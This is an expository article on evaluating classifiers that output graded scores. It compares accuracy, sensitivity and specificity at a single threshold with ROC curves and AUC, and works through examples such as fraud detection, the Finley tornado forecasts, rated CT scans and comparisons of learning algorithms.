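# AUC compared with sensitivity, specificity and accuracy for models that output graded scores

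## Graded scores, thresholds and the measures taken at one threshold

A graded score is an output that can take more than two ordered values. Examples include a radiologist's suspicion rating from 1 to 5, a lender's estimated probability of default, and the number between 0 and 1 that a spam filter gives an email. The scored items are either positives, which have the property sought, such as disease, default or spam, or negatives, which lack it. Positives are meant to receive higher scores. Sensitivity, specificity and accuracy measure how well a model achieves this at one chosen cut-off, while the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) measures it across all possible cut-offs. A model can therefore do well on one kind of measure and poorly on the other.

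### Ranking and sorting

Scores can be used to rank items or to sort them into two groups. Ranking puts the items in order, from most to least suspicious. Sorting needs a threshold, the score at or above which an item counts as positive. A bank's fraud team that can check fifty payments a day needs only a ranking, since the staff start at the top of the list and stop when the day ends. A card terminal that must approve or refuse each payment on the spot needs a threshold.

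A ranking depends only on the order of the scores, so the list would not change if the bank halved every score. Howard, Qi and Silva (2026) therefore note in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* that a score need not be a probability. A model can rank well without calibration, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In a calibrated model, a score of 0.7 corresponds to a 70% chance of fraud.

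A ranking also contains more information than a split into two groups. Choosing a cutoff in the ranking produces a split, but the split does not preserve the order within each group.

### Four counts and five measures

Take an invented set of 1,000 card payments, of which 10 are fraudulent. The frauds are the positives, the other 990 payments are the negatives, and the prevalence, the share of positives among all items, is 1%. A model scores each payment between 0 and 1, and the bank flags every payment that scores 0.5 or more. Suppose that it flags 107 payments and that 8 of them are frauds. Every payment then falls under one of four counts:

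| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 8 true positives (TP) | 2 false negatives (FN) | 10 |
| Honest | 99 false positives (FP) | 891 true negatives (TN) | 990 |

All the usual measures at one threshold are ratios of these counts.

- Sensitivity is the share of positives that the bank flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 8/10 = 0.80. Writers on machine learning usually call it recall or the true positive rate.
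- Specificity is the share of negatives that it leaves alone: TN / (TN + FP) = 891/990 = 0.90.
- The false positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags: FP / (TN + FP) = 99/990 = 0.10, which is 1 minus specificity.
- Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged items that are positive: TP / (TP + FP) = 8/107 = 0.075.
- Accuracy is the share of all items classified correctly: (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) = 899/1,000 = 0.899.

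Sensitivity is calculated only from frauds and specificity only from honest payments, so adding more honest payments of the same kind would leave both unchanged. Precision depends on both classes, so it shifts with prevalence, often sharply. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, held sensitivity and specificity fixed and lowered prevalence from 0.5 to 0.001, and precision fell from 0.889 to 0.008. Those figures correspond to the bank example's sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.90. At the first prevalence, nearly nine in ten flagged payments would be fraudulent, and at the second, fewer than one in a hundred. The calculation assumes that frauds and honest payments each keep the same spread of scores as prevalence changes, but a new population may well differ in other ways too.

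Accuracy also depends on prevalence, because it is a weighted average of the two class-wise rates:

accuracy = sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)

In the bank example, accuracy is 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.899. Specificity has 99 times the weight of sensitivity only because honest payments are 99 times as common as fraudulent ones. Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, showed how prevalence affects the accuracy of the exercise electrocardiogram for coronary disease, using published data on 350 patients. The test's sensitivity was about 60% and its specificity about 91%. Its accuracy would be 0.894 at a prevalence of 5%, 0.755 at 50% and 0.631 at 90%, even though its sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

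### Accuracy when one class dominates

Suppose the bank stops using the model and flags nothing. It then classifies all 990 honest payments correctly and all 10 frauds incorrectly, so accuracy is 990/1,000, or 99%. Sensitivity is zero, and precision is undefined because no payments are flagged. Flagging nothing has higher accuracy (0.990) than the model (0.899), even though the model caught eight of the ten frauds.

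Flagging nothing gets every negative right. Compared with that, any other rule gains one correct classification for each true positive and loses one for each false positive, so its accuracy is higher only if its true positives outnumber its false positives, meaning its precision is above one half. When positives are rare, very few useful detectors meet that condition. A bank would happily check a dozen honest payments to stop one large fraud, but flagging those payments would result in eleven fewer correct classifications than flagging nothing.

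*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes an early case of this problem. In 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experimental tornado forecasting programme. Of 2,803 forecasts, 28 correctly predicted a tornado, 72 predicted one that did not occur, 23 missed one, and 2,680 correctly predicted none, so 96.6% were correct. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Finley's precision was 28%, and it would have had to be at least 50% for his accuracy to match that forecaster's.

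But Finley's forecasts were informative. He correctly forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes, a sensitivity of 0.55, with a false positive rate under 3%. That November, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a measure equivalent to sensitivity minus the false positive rate. Finley scores 0.523 on it, and a forecaster who always says "no tornado" scores 0.

Modern data show the same pattern less starkly. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on two standard datasets in which positives are the minority. Its accuracy was 0.815 at predicting credit card defaults and 0.903 at predicting which bank customers would respond to a marketing campaign. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between predicted and actual labels, was 0.385 and 0.446 respectively. Accuracy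 and correlation are on different scales, so the gap between them means little in itself. Still, most readers told that a model is right nine times in ten would expect a correlation well above 0.4.

Accuracy can hide important differences between two tests even when they are compared on the same patients, where prevalence cannot differ. Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, gave an example in which two hypothetical tests, A and B, are applied to the same 1,200 cases, of which 200 are positive. Test A has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90, while test B has 0.40 and 0.96. Each makes 1,040 correct decisions, for an accuracy of 0.87, yet B misses 120 of the 200 sick patients and A misses 60. Which test a doctor should prefer depends on whether a missed case or a false alarm does more harm, but accuracy counts them as equal. The tie also depends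 on the case mix. If 60% of the cases were positive, A's accuracy would be 0.78 and B's 0.62.

### Moving the threshold

Reporting sensitivity and specificity as a pair deals with both faults of accuracy. It separates the two kinds of error and takes prevalence out of the figures. It leaves another difficulty in place, because the bank chose to flag payments at 0.5 and could have chosen otherwise. Here is the same invented model, with the same scores for the same 1,000 payments, at five thresholds:

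| Threshold | TP | FP | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above every score | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.000 | undefined | 0.990 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 11 | 0.40 | 0.989 | 0.267 | 0.983 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 99 | 0.80 | 0.900 | 0.075 | 0.899 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 396 | 1.00 | 0.600 | 0.025 | 0.604 |
| 0 | 10 | 990 | 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Sensitivity rises down the table and specificity falls. When the bank lowers the threshold, every payment it had already flagged stays flagged and others may be added, so the numbers of true and false positives can only increase or stay level. Lowering the threshold therefore never reduces sensitivity or raises specificity, for any scorer and any data. Precision and accuracy can move either way, though with positives this rare, accuracy depends mostly on the number of false alarms.

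Any model, even one that assigns scores at random, can produce the top and bottom rows, because flagging nothing gives a specificity of 1 and flagging everything gives a sensitivity of 1. A claim that a detector "catches 100% of cases" is therefore uninformative without the specificity at the same threshold.

Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is a better guide than accuracy for comparisons at one threshold. It is 0.5 for the bank that flags nothing and reaches its highest value in the table, 0.85, at the threshold of 0.5. But it also weights the two kinds of error in a fixed ratio. One missed fraud lowers sensitivity by 1/10 and one false alarm lowers specificity by 1/990, so balanced accuracy treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Accuracy treats them as equally bad, and neither ratio is based on what a fraud costs the bank.

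Small changes in score around the threshold can also produce large changes in the measures. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) includes an example with ten patients, only one of whom is ill. One model gives that patient a probability of 0.49 and another gives 0.51. With the customary cut-off of 0.5, this difference alone can raise accuracy from 80% to 90%, and it raises sensitivity from 0 to 1, although it is too small to make the second model much better.

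Sensitivity and specificity describe a model at a particular threshold. Baygin and colleagues note that any reported figure depends on the test set and the threshold as much as on the model. According to Google's online machine learning course, accuracy, recall, false positive rate and precision all "change when the threshold changes". *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls the threshold "a decision parameter, not a model parameter". When humans read the images, the threshold may not be written down. Metz observed that a radiologist's threshold for calling an image positive depends on personal style, how common the radiologist thinks the disease is, and the expected consequences of each kind of mistake.

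One pair of sensitivity and specificity figures for each of Metz's two tests is therefore not enough to show which test is better. Test B has lower sensitivity and higher specificity than test A. It might be a poorer test, or it might be as good or better but have readers who demand more evidence before they call a case positive.

Conversely, two models can have identical measures at one threshold but rank the cases differently. Suppose a second fraud model also flags 107 payments at 0.5, and 8 of them are frauds. Its four counts match those of the first model, and so does every measure in the list above. But suppose the first model ranks its 8 frauds at the top of the 107 and the second ranks them at the bottom. An investigator working down the first list finds all 8 in eight checks, while one working down the second checks 99 legitimate payments before reaching a fraud. The measures at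 0.5 don't reflect this difference because they depend only on which side of the threshold each payment falls.

### One threshold or all of them

Whether to judge a model at a single threshold or over all of them depends partly on whether the threshold is already fixed. Automated external defibrillators, the shock devices kept in public places, must classify a heart rhythm as needing a shock or not. *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel* (2026) describes a classifier that does this during chest compressions. It must meet American Heart Association criteria, which set separate requirements for sensitivity and specificity. The specificity requirement is harder to meet, so the classifier uses a threshold of 0.70 instead of the default 0.5, which lowers its sensitivity somewhat. This threshold had the highest specificity among those that met the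 required minimum sensitivity on validation data kept apart from the final test. A device in use has only one threshold, so its performance at other thresholds does not affect the patient.

A developer may have to choose among several scoring models before anyone has fixed a cut-off, and a vendor's customers may each set their own. In these cases, comparing models at a threshold of 0.5 may favour whichever model happens to have its scores conveniently placed around that number. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a review of 32 performance measures, puts discrimination, the ability to give positives higher scores than negatives, in a separate domain from classification, which concerns results at a threshold. Its other domains are calibration, overall performance and clinical utility, and a model can do well in one domain and badly in another.

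## Building the ROC curve and AUC from 109 rated CT scans

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a scorer's sensitivity against its false positive rate at every threshold, and the AUC is the area under that curve. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained both to radiologists with a data set small enough to check by hand. One reader rated computed tomography (CT) scans of 109 patients with neurological problems on a five-point scale: 1 for definitely normal, 2 for probably normal, 3 for questionable, 4 for probably abnormal and 5 for definitely abnormal. The positives are the scans of the 51 patients who had disease, and the negatives are the scans of the 58 who did not.

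| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal scans | 33 | 6 | 6 | 11 | 2 | 58 |
| Abnormal scans | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 33 | 51 |

Abnormal scans generally received higher ratings than normal scans, but the two groups overlap. Three abnormal scans received a 1 and two normal scans received a 5.

### Four thresholds from one set of ratings

The reader never said yes or no, but a rating scale contains several yes-or-no decisions. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, describe it as a way of setting a range of thresholds at once. An analyst can count only the 5s as positive, then the 4s and 5s, and so on down the scale. Five grades give four useful thresholds:

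| Threshold | TP | FP | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33 | 2 | 0.647 | 0.034 | 0.966 | 0.817 |
| 4 or more | 44 | 13 | 0.863 | 0.224 | 0.776 | 0.817 |
| 3 or more | 46 | 19 | 0.902 | 0.328 | 0.672 | 0.780 |
| 2 or more | 48 | 25 | 0.941 | 0.431 | 0.569 | 0.743 |

Thresholds 4 and 5 both classify 89 of the 109 scans correctly. At 4, the 20 errors are 7 missed abnormal scans and 13 false alarms. At 5, they are 18 misses and 2 false alarms. The totals match because 11 of the 22 scans that the reader rated 4 were normal and 11 were abnormal. Raising the threshold to 5 therefore corrects 11 false alarms but adds 11 misses. A doctor would hardly regard the two thresholds as interchangeable, since threshold 5 misses more than a third of the diseased patients.

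Metz's two hypothetical tests also tied on accuracy, but they were different tests. Here all four rows use the same ratings from the same reader, and only the threshold changes. Accuracy still ranges from 74% to 82%, although the reader's ability to tell the scans apart is the same in every row.

### Plotting the curve

The ROC curve has the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis. Each threshold gives one point. Flagging nothing gives the bottom left corner, (0, 0), and flagging everything gives the top right corner, (1, 1). The four thresholds in between give (0.034, 0.647), (0.224, 0.863), (0.328, 0.902) and (0.431, 0.941). Joining the six points with straight lines produces the empirical ROC curve, which rises almost vertically at first and then flattens towards the top right.

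The slope of each line is the share of abnormal scans with a given rating divided by the share of normal scans with that rating. For a rating of 5 it is (33/51)/(2/58), or about 19. For a 4 it is 1.1, for a 3 or a 2 it is 0.38, and for a 1 it is 0.10. So a 5 from this reader is strong evidence of disease, but a 4 is very weak evidence, even though the scale calls it "probably abnormal". Swets and colleagues use the slope to measure how strict a threshold is, where a steeper slope means a stricter threshold.

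If the ratings were unrelated to disease, each threshold would flag about the same share of normal and abnormal scans, and the points would lie near the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A perfect reader's curve would run straight up the left side and then along the top.

ROC curves also show whether the difference in sensitivity and specificity between Metz's two hypothetical tests reflects how well they separate diseased from healthy patients or only where their thresholds are set, as Metz (2006) explains in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis*. If the points of both tests lie on one curve, changing the threshold would make either test match the other. If one curve lies above the other everywhere, its test is better because it has higher sensitivity at any false positive rate. If the curves cross, neither test is better at every false positive rate, and a single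 summary of each curve can mislead.

### The area by trapezoids

The AUC reduces the curve to one number. Vertical lines from the points divide the area under the curve into five strips, the first a triangle and the rest trapezoids. The area of each strip is its width multiplied by the average of its two heights. Its width is the share of normal scans with one particular rating, because lowering the threshold by one grade adds those scans to the false positives.

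| Rating added | Width | Average height | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2/58 | 16.5/51 | 0.0112 |
| 4 | 11/58 | 38.5/51 | 0.1432 |
| 3 | 6/58 | 45/51 | 0.0913 |
| 2 | 6/58 | 47/51 | 0.0953 |
| 1 | 33/58 | 49.5/51 | 0.5522 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.8932 |

The AUC is 0.893. The diagonal has an area of 0.5 and a perfect curve has an area of 1.

More than 60% of the area under this reader's curve lies in the last strip, where the curve is a straight line from the point for threshold 2 to the top-right corner. *Empirical AUC*, a chapter of an online textbook on ROC methods, advises plotting the data to check for long stretches like this with no observed points. Here the stretch has little effect on the area because sensitivity is already 0.941 where the line begins. Whatever path the true curve takes to the corner, the area can change by at most 0.017 in either direction.

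### The area by counting pairs

Hanley and McNeil's main point was that the same number has a meaning that needs no geometry. Take one abnormal and one normal scan at random, and ask whether the abnormal scan has the higher rating. There are 58 × 51 = 2,958 such pairs. A pair scores 1 if the abnormal scan has the higher rating, 0 if the normal scan does, and one half if the ratings are equal, as though the reader had tossed a coin. The sum is easiest to do one rating at a time:

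| Rating of the normal scan | Normal scans | Abnormal scans with a higher rating | Abnormal scans with the same rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 33 | 2 × 16.5 = 33 |
| 4 | 11 | 33 | 11 | 11 × 38.5 = 423.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 44 | 2 | 6 × 45 = 270 |
| 2 | 6 | 46 | 2 | 6 × 47 = 282 |
| 1 | 33 | 48 | 3 | 33 × 49.5 = 1,633.5 |
| Total | 58 | | | 2,642 |

Dividing 2,642 by 2,958 gives 0.893 again. In full, the reader ranked 2,487 pairs correctly, tied 310 and reversed 161.

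The agreement is not a coincidence of this data set, as a comparison of the two tables shows. The strip for rating 4 has a width of 11/58 and an average height of 38.5/51, so its area is 423.5/2,958. The pairs that contain a normal scan rated 4 contribute 423.5 to the score, which is also 423.5/2,958 of the maximum. The two calculations are the same multiplication in a different order. At the left edge of a strip, the height of the curve is the share of abnormal scans with a higher rating. At the right edge, it is the share with a higher or equal rating. Halfway between these is the share with a higher rating plus half the share with the same rating, and that is the average score of a normal scan in that strip. Adding the strips gives the rule for any data:

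AUC = P(positive scores higher) + ½ × P(scores are equal)

Ties count as half because the straight line across a strip cuts in half the small rectangle that the tied scans occupy. A model whose scores never tie produces a stepped curve, so no pairs count as half.

*Empirical AUC* gives a formal version of the argument, adapted from a 1975 paper by Donald Bamber, that uses horizontal slices instead of vertical ones. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed, only on their order.

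The average score over all pairs is the Wilcoxon statistic, also known as the Mann–Whitney statistic. Statisticians have used it since the 1940s to test whether values in one group tend to be higher than values in another. If the two groups have the same distribution of values, its expected value is 0.5, which is also the area under the diagonal. Bamber's paper showed that the statistic equals the area under the ROC curve, so researchers could apply existing results about the statistic, including its margin of error, to that area.

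The AUC of 0.893 is the reader's success rate on pairs of scans, not on single scans, where the best accuracy at any threshold was 81.7%. In a pair, the reader knows that exactly one scan is abnormal, but a doctor seeing a patient has no such information. According to Metz, the AUC is also the sensitivity averaged over all specificities from 0 to 1, and equally the specificity averaged over all sensitivities.

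### Radar, hearing tests and forced choice

ROC curves came from work on detecting signals in noise. According to Acoustics Today (2021), the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan developed signal detection theory in the 1950s. Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers about ideal signal detectors, and Spike Tanner applied the ideas to human perception. David Green and John Swets extended Tanner's work into a general theory of how people detect and distinguish sensations, especially sounds. Swets later applied the method to medical diagnosis, according to *John Swets*, an award profile from the Association for Psychological Science.

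The pair interpretation also came from these experiments. In a two-alternative forced choice experiment, a listener hears two intervals, one with noise alone and one with a faint signal added, and must say which contained the signal. Green and Swets showed in their 1966 book that the listener's expected share of correct answers equals the area under the ROC curve from ordinary yes-or-no trials. Macmillan and Creelman (1996), in *Triangles in ROC space*, credit the theorem to a 1964 paper by Green and stress that it requires no assumption about the distributions of signal and noise. It does assume that the listener has no bias towards either interval.

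A radiology department could run the same experiment by showing readers one normal and one abnormal scan side by side, but Hanley and McNeil explained why it is more efficient to have readers rate each scan separately. The analyst then pairs the scans and uses the ratings to infer which scan in each pair the reader would have picked. Each scan is used in dozens of comparisons instead of one. The ratings also yield sensitivity and specificity, which the side-by-side (forced choice) experiment does not.

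### The standard error of an AUC

Another 109 patients would have given a somewhat different area. Hanley and McNeil estimated how much such areas vary from sample to sample with this formula, in which A is the AUC, P the number of positives and N the number of negatives:

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (N − 1)(Q2 − A²)] / (P × N)}

Q1 is the chance that two random positives both score higher than one random negative. Q2 is the chance that one random positive scores higher than two random negatives. For the CT scans, Q1 is 0.818 and Q2 is 0.831. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.095, 1.022 and 1.909. Dividing their sum by 2,958 gives 0.00102, whose square root is 0.032.

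The second and third terms account for the overlap between pairs. If the reader badly misrates one normal scan, the error affects all 51 pairs that contain it. With 2,958 unrelated pairs, only the first term would remain and the standard error would be under 0.006. The actual standard error is 0.032, about what 93 unrelated pairs would give. The rating method still uses scans more efficiently than a forced choice experiment. Hanley and McNeil calculated that, at an AUC of 0.9, a forced choice experiment would need 100 separate pairs, or 200 scans, to reach a standard error of 0.03.

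The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, from roughly 0.83 to 0.96, so the data are compatible with either a good or an outstanding reader. Halving the width of the interval would require four times as many scans. For an expected AUC of 0.85, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of 0.044 with 40 normal and 40 abnormal scans, and 0.036 with 60 of each.

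Comparing two tests requires even larger samples. If the true areas were 0.825 and 0.90, a study would need 176 normal and 176 abnormal patients for each test for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference (one-sided, at the 5% level). If a study with 50 patients in each group reports no difference, that is therefore weak evidence that the tests perform equally well. These sample sizes assume separate patients for each test. When both tests examine the same patients, an analysis that accounts for the pairing can detect the same difference with fewer patients.

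The smaller class has the most effect on the standard error. Hanley and McNeil also give approximations for Q1 and Q2 that need only the AUC, A: Q1 = A/(2 − A) and Q2 = 2A²/(1 + A). The fraud model in the previous section, with its 10 frauds and 990 honest payments, has an AUC of 0.926 by trapezoids. These approximations give it a standard error of 0.058, nearly twice that for the CT scans, even though the sample is nine times as large. Adding another 8,910 honest payments would leave the standard error at 0.058, because the uncertainty comes almost entirely from having only ten frauds.

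The standard error of the AUC varies slightly with the method used to calculate it. For the same 109 scans, the manual entry for *roctab*, a command in the statistics package Stata, gives 0.0307 by the default method, which Elizabeth DeLong and two colleagues published in 1988, and 0.0320 by Hanley and McNeil's. In *Comparative assessment of three common algorithms for estimating the variance*, Cleves (2002) compared three methods by drawing 5,000 simulated samples under each of 100 combinations of sample size, overlap and spread. On coarse rating scales, Hanley and McNeil's formula usually gave too large a standard error, which makes tests based on it too cautious. When the groups were well separated and had only ten cases each, all three methods gave standard errors that were too small, so a very high AUC from a very small study is less certain than its confidence interval suggests.

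### Smooth curves and the coarseness of five grades

Hanley and McNeil also calculated the area under a smooth curve. They assumed that the reader's underlying suspicion varies continuously, with one bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution for normal scans and another for abnormal scans, and that the five ratings divide this continuous scale into bands. They fitted this model by maximum likelihood, which finds the two distributions that make the observed ratings most probable, and obtained an area of 0.911 with a standard error of 0.030.

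The smooth area is larger than the trapezoidal area of 0.893 because the smooth curve lies above the straight lines between the points. If the reader had used a finer scale and ranked all 310 tied pairs correctly, the AUC would have been 0.946, and if the reader had ranked them all wrongly, it would have been 0.841. The trapezoidal area counts half of these pairs as correct. The smooth area of 0.911 is equivalent to counting about two thirds as correct, which is plausible for a reader who ranks untied pairs correctly far more often than not. The difference of 0.018 is smaller than one standard error, so the choice of method matters less here than the sample size.

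Assuming two bell curves is less restrictive than it looks, because the ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores. The binormal model requires only that some stretching of the scale would make both distributions roughly Gaussian. Hanley (1996), in *The Use of the 'Binormal' Model for Parametric ROC Analysis*, tested this with pairs of distributions chosen without regard to Gaussian shape. After a rescaling that made the healthy group Gaussian, the diseased group usually looked close to Gaussian too, though Hanley judged this by eye. Metz cautions that fitted curves can take unsuitable shapes when there are few cases or the ratings fall into only a few categories. A model that outputs many distinct scores rarely needs a fitted curve, because its scores have few ties and the empirical curve is already nearly smooth.

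### Why graded scores favour the AUC

The CT reader's AUC uses all five ratings and doesn't require choosing which ratings count as positive. At a threshold of 4, scans rated 1 and scans rated 3 both count as negative, although 3 of the 36 scans rated 1 were abnormal, compared with 2 of the 8 rated 3.

The AUC also doesn't change with prevalence, provided that the scores within each class keep the same distribution. Suppose the study had included twice as many normal scans, with 66, 12, 12, 22 and 4 scans at ratings 1 to 5. The ROC curve would stay the same, since the numerator and denominator of each false positive rate would both double. The total score over all pairs and the number of pairs would also double, so the AUC would still be 0.893. Accuracy, which is equal at thresholds 4 and 5 in the original data, would fall to 80.2% at threshold 4 and rise to 86.8% at threshold 5. Precision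 would fall at every threshold.

Hanley and McNeil saw this as a way to judge an imaging method apart from the setting where doctors use it. They noted that the area gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, while a real decision also depends on how common the disease is and the harm each kind of error does. The condition about fixed distributions also matters because, as Metz points out, the height of an ROC curve depends partly on the mix of early and advanced disease among the positives. A hospital that sees mainly advanced cases would probably record a higher AUC than a screening clinic, even with the same reader.

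## Comparing learning algorithms by accuracy and by AUC

Machine learning researchers compare algorithms by training each one on the same data and testing its predictions on items kept out of training. Until the late 1990s they nearly always compared accuracy. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, point out that this assumes that the class proportions are fairly balanced and will stay constant, and that both kinds of error are equally serious. Neither assumption holds for most real applications. Radiologists had already used ROC curves for more than a decade when two studies, in 1997 and 1998, applied them to learning algorithms.

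### Six algorithms on six medical datasets

*The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve* (Bradley, 1997) tested two decision trees, two neural networks, a nearest-neighbour method and a quadratic discriminant, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class. The six medical datasets had 113 to 768 cases each. Bradley split each dataset into ten parts, tested on each part after training on the other nine, and averaged the results. Bradley obtained ROC curves by varying either each algorithm's threshold or the relative weight it gave to the two kinds of error.

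Accuracy and AUC mostly agreed about which algorithms did well, but there were some striking exceptions:

| Dataset | Algorithm | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding after heart surgery | C4.5 decision tree | 0.717 | 0.487 |
| Bleeding after heart surgery | Quadratic discriminant | 0.791 | 0.733 |
| Heart disease (Cleveland) | Perceptron | 0.750 | 0.912 |
| Heart disease (Cleveland) | Quadratic discriminant | 0.863 | 0.908 |
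| Cervical cell nuclei | Perceptron | 0.850 | 0.978 |
| Cervical cell nuclei | Multiscale decision tree | 0.850 | 0.887 |

A quarter of the heart surgery patients bled excessively, so always predicting no excessive bleeding would have been right about 75% of the time. C4.5 was right 71.7% of the time, and its AUC was about what random scores would give. Bradley attributed this to pruning, the removal of branches to simplify a tree, which made C4.5 predict excessive bleeding very rarely.

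By contrast, the perceptron, a neural network with a single unit, had one of the lowest accuracies on the Cleveland data but the highest AUC. It ranked patients about as well as the quadratic discriminant did, so its low accuracy probably came from a badly placed threshold. This matters when comparing algorithms because a developer can move a threshold after training more easily than they can fix a poor ranking.

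Bradley also found significant differences between the algorithms on five of the six datasets for accuracy, at the 5% level, and on all six for AUC, at the 1% level. He concluded that AUC was the more sensitive measure. The experiment also supported Hanley and McNeil's formula for the standard error of an AUC. The formula gave 0.0770 on average, and the observed standard deviation across the ten test parts averaged 0.0771.

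Bradley recommended AUC over accuracy when a comparison needs a single number or nobody has yet chosen a threshold. But for one application, Bradley advised fixing the required sensitivity and then choosing the classifier with the highest specificity at that sensitivity.

### Dominance and crossing curves

One ROC curve dominates another if it is at least as high at every false positive rate. If the curves cross, neither dominates, as Metz explained for diagnostic tests.

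Provost and Fawcett illustrate this with two models, Ra and Rb, that rank the same 50 positives and 50 negatives. Ra recognises 20 of the positives, puts them at the top of its list and orders the other 80 cases at random. Rb recognises 20 of the negatives, puts them at the bottom and orders the other 80 at random. The table gives the number of positives that a user would expect to find by working down each list:

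| Cases selected | Positives found with Ra | Positives found with Rb |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 31.25 | 31.25 |
| 80 | 42.5 | 50 |

Ra and Rb both have an AUC of 0.70, but Ra is better for selecting fewer than 50 cases and Rb is better for selecting more. In Ra's list, 40% of the positives rank above every negative and the other 60% rank above half of the negatives on average, so the AUC is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.70. Rb has the same AUC because 40% of its negatives rank below every positive and the other 60% rank below half of the positives on average.

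A higher AUC would not settle the choice either. If Rb recognised 25 negatives instead of 20, its AUC would rise to 0.75, but its first 20 cases would still contain only about 13 positives, compared with Ra's 20. Ra would therefore still be better for users who can tolerate only a very low false positive rate, as with many detectors of rare events.

Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi (1998), in *The Case Against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms*, examined how often ROC curves cross. They chose ten datasets from the UCI repository, a public benchmark collection. Each dataset had at least 250 items, and decision trees classified less than 95% of them correctly. The algorithms were a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour method with several settings, naive Bayes (which treats each feature as independent evidence) and bagging (which combines many trees trained on random samples of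 the data).

A single algorithm had the best ROC curve throughout on only one of the ten datasets, Vehicle. On some of the others, the best curves were very close, so a crossing there would have made little practical difference. Provost and Fawcett also went back to Bradley's six medical datasets and found no dominant algorithm on any of them. Provost and colleagues concluded that the results raised "serious concerns" about comparing classifiers by accuracy. But crossing curves are a problem for any single-number measure, and Provost and Fawcett criticize AUC for the same reason.

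### Costs and the convex hull

Which point on a set of ROC curves is best depends on prevalence and on what each kind of error costs. The expected cost per item is:

cost = prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a miss + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate × cost of a false alarm

Points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line, whose slope is:

slope = (cost of a false alarm × share of negatives) / (cost of a miss × share of positives)

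The best point is the one that touches the highest such line. If negatives outnumber positives five to one and the two errors are equally bad, the slope is 5, which favours a strict threshold near the left edge of the graph. If a miss is instead 25 times as bad as a false alarm, the slope is 1/5, which favours a lenient threshold.

The convex hull of the curves follows the path of a string pulled tight over all of them, from the bottom left corner to the top right. A model can have the lowest expected cost only where its curve touches the hull. For Ra and Rb, the hull runs straight up to a sensitivity of 0.4, where Ra selects its top 20 cases. It then follows a line with a slope of 1 to a false positive rate of 0.6 and a sensitivity of 1, where Rb selects its top 80. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, Ra's top 20 is therefore the best choice if false alarms cost more than misses,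 and Rb's top 80 is the best if misses cost more.

The two curves cross at a false positive rate of 0.375, where both models have a sensitivity of 0.625 and the hull has 0.775. A system can reach the hull's sensitivity at that rate by applying Rb's rule to a random 62.5% of cases and Ra's rule to the rest. The area under the hull is 0.82, compared with 0.70 for either model. Provost and Fawcett prove that a hybrid built in this way matches or beats every available model at any combination of costs and prevalence, but they assume that the measured points are accurate. With a small test set, the hull follows whichever curve happened to do best at each point, so it will tend to overstate the hybrid's later performance.

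On real data, the best algorithm can change with the slope. On the UCI dataset for recognising road surfaces in images, naive Bayes was best at slopes below 0.38 and bagged trees were best at higher slopes. If negatives were three times as common as positives, bagged trees would be the better choice unless a miss cost at least eight times as much as a false alarm. On the Satimage dataset, the best algorithm changed six times as the slope increased.

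### Ten items with the same accuracy

Ling, Huang and Zhang (2003), in *AUC*, made a mathematical case for AUC over accuracy. They began with two classifiers that each score the same number of positives and negatives, five of each. Listed from lowest to highest score, the true classes are:

- Classifier 1: − − − − + − + + + +
- Classifier 2: + − − − − + + + + −

If each classifier labels its top five items positive, each makes one miss and one false alarm, so both have an accuracy of 80%. The five positives and five negatives form 25 positive-negative pairs. Classifier 1 ranks the negative higher in only one of them, the pair in the middle of its list, so its AUC is 24/25, or 0.96. Classifier 2 ranks one positive last, below all five negatives, and one negative first, above the other four positives as well. It therefore ranks nine pairs in the wrong order, and its AUC is 16/25, or 0.64.

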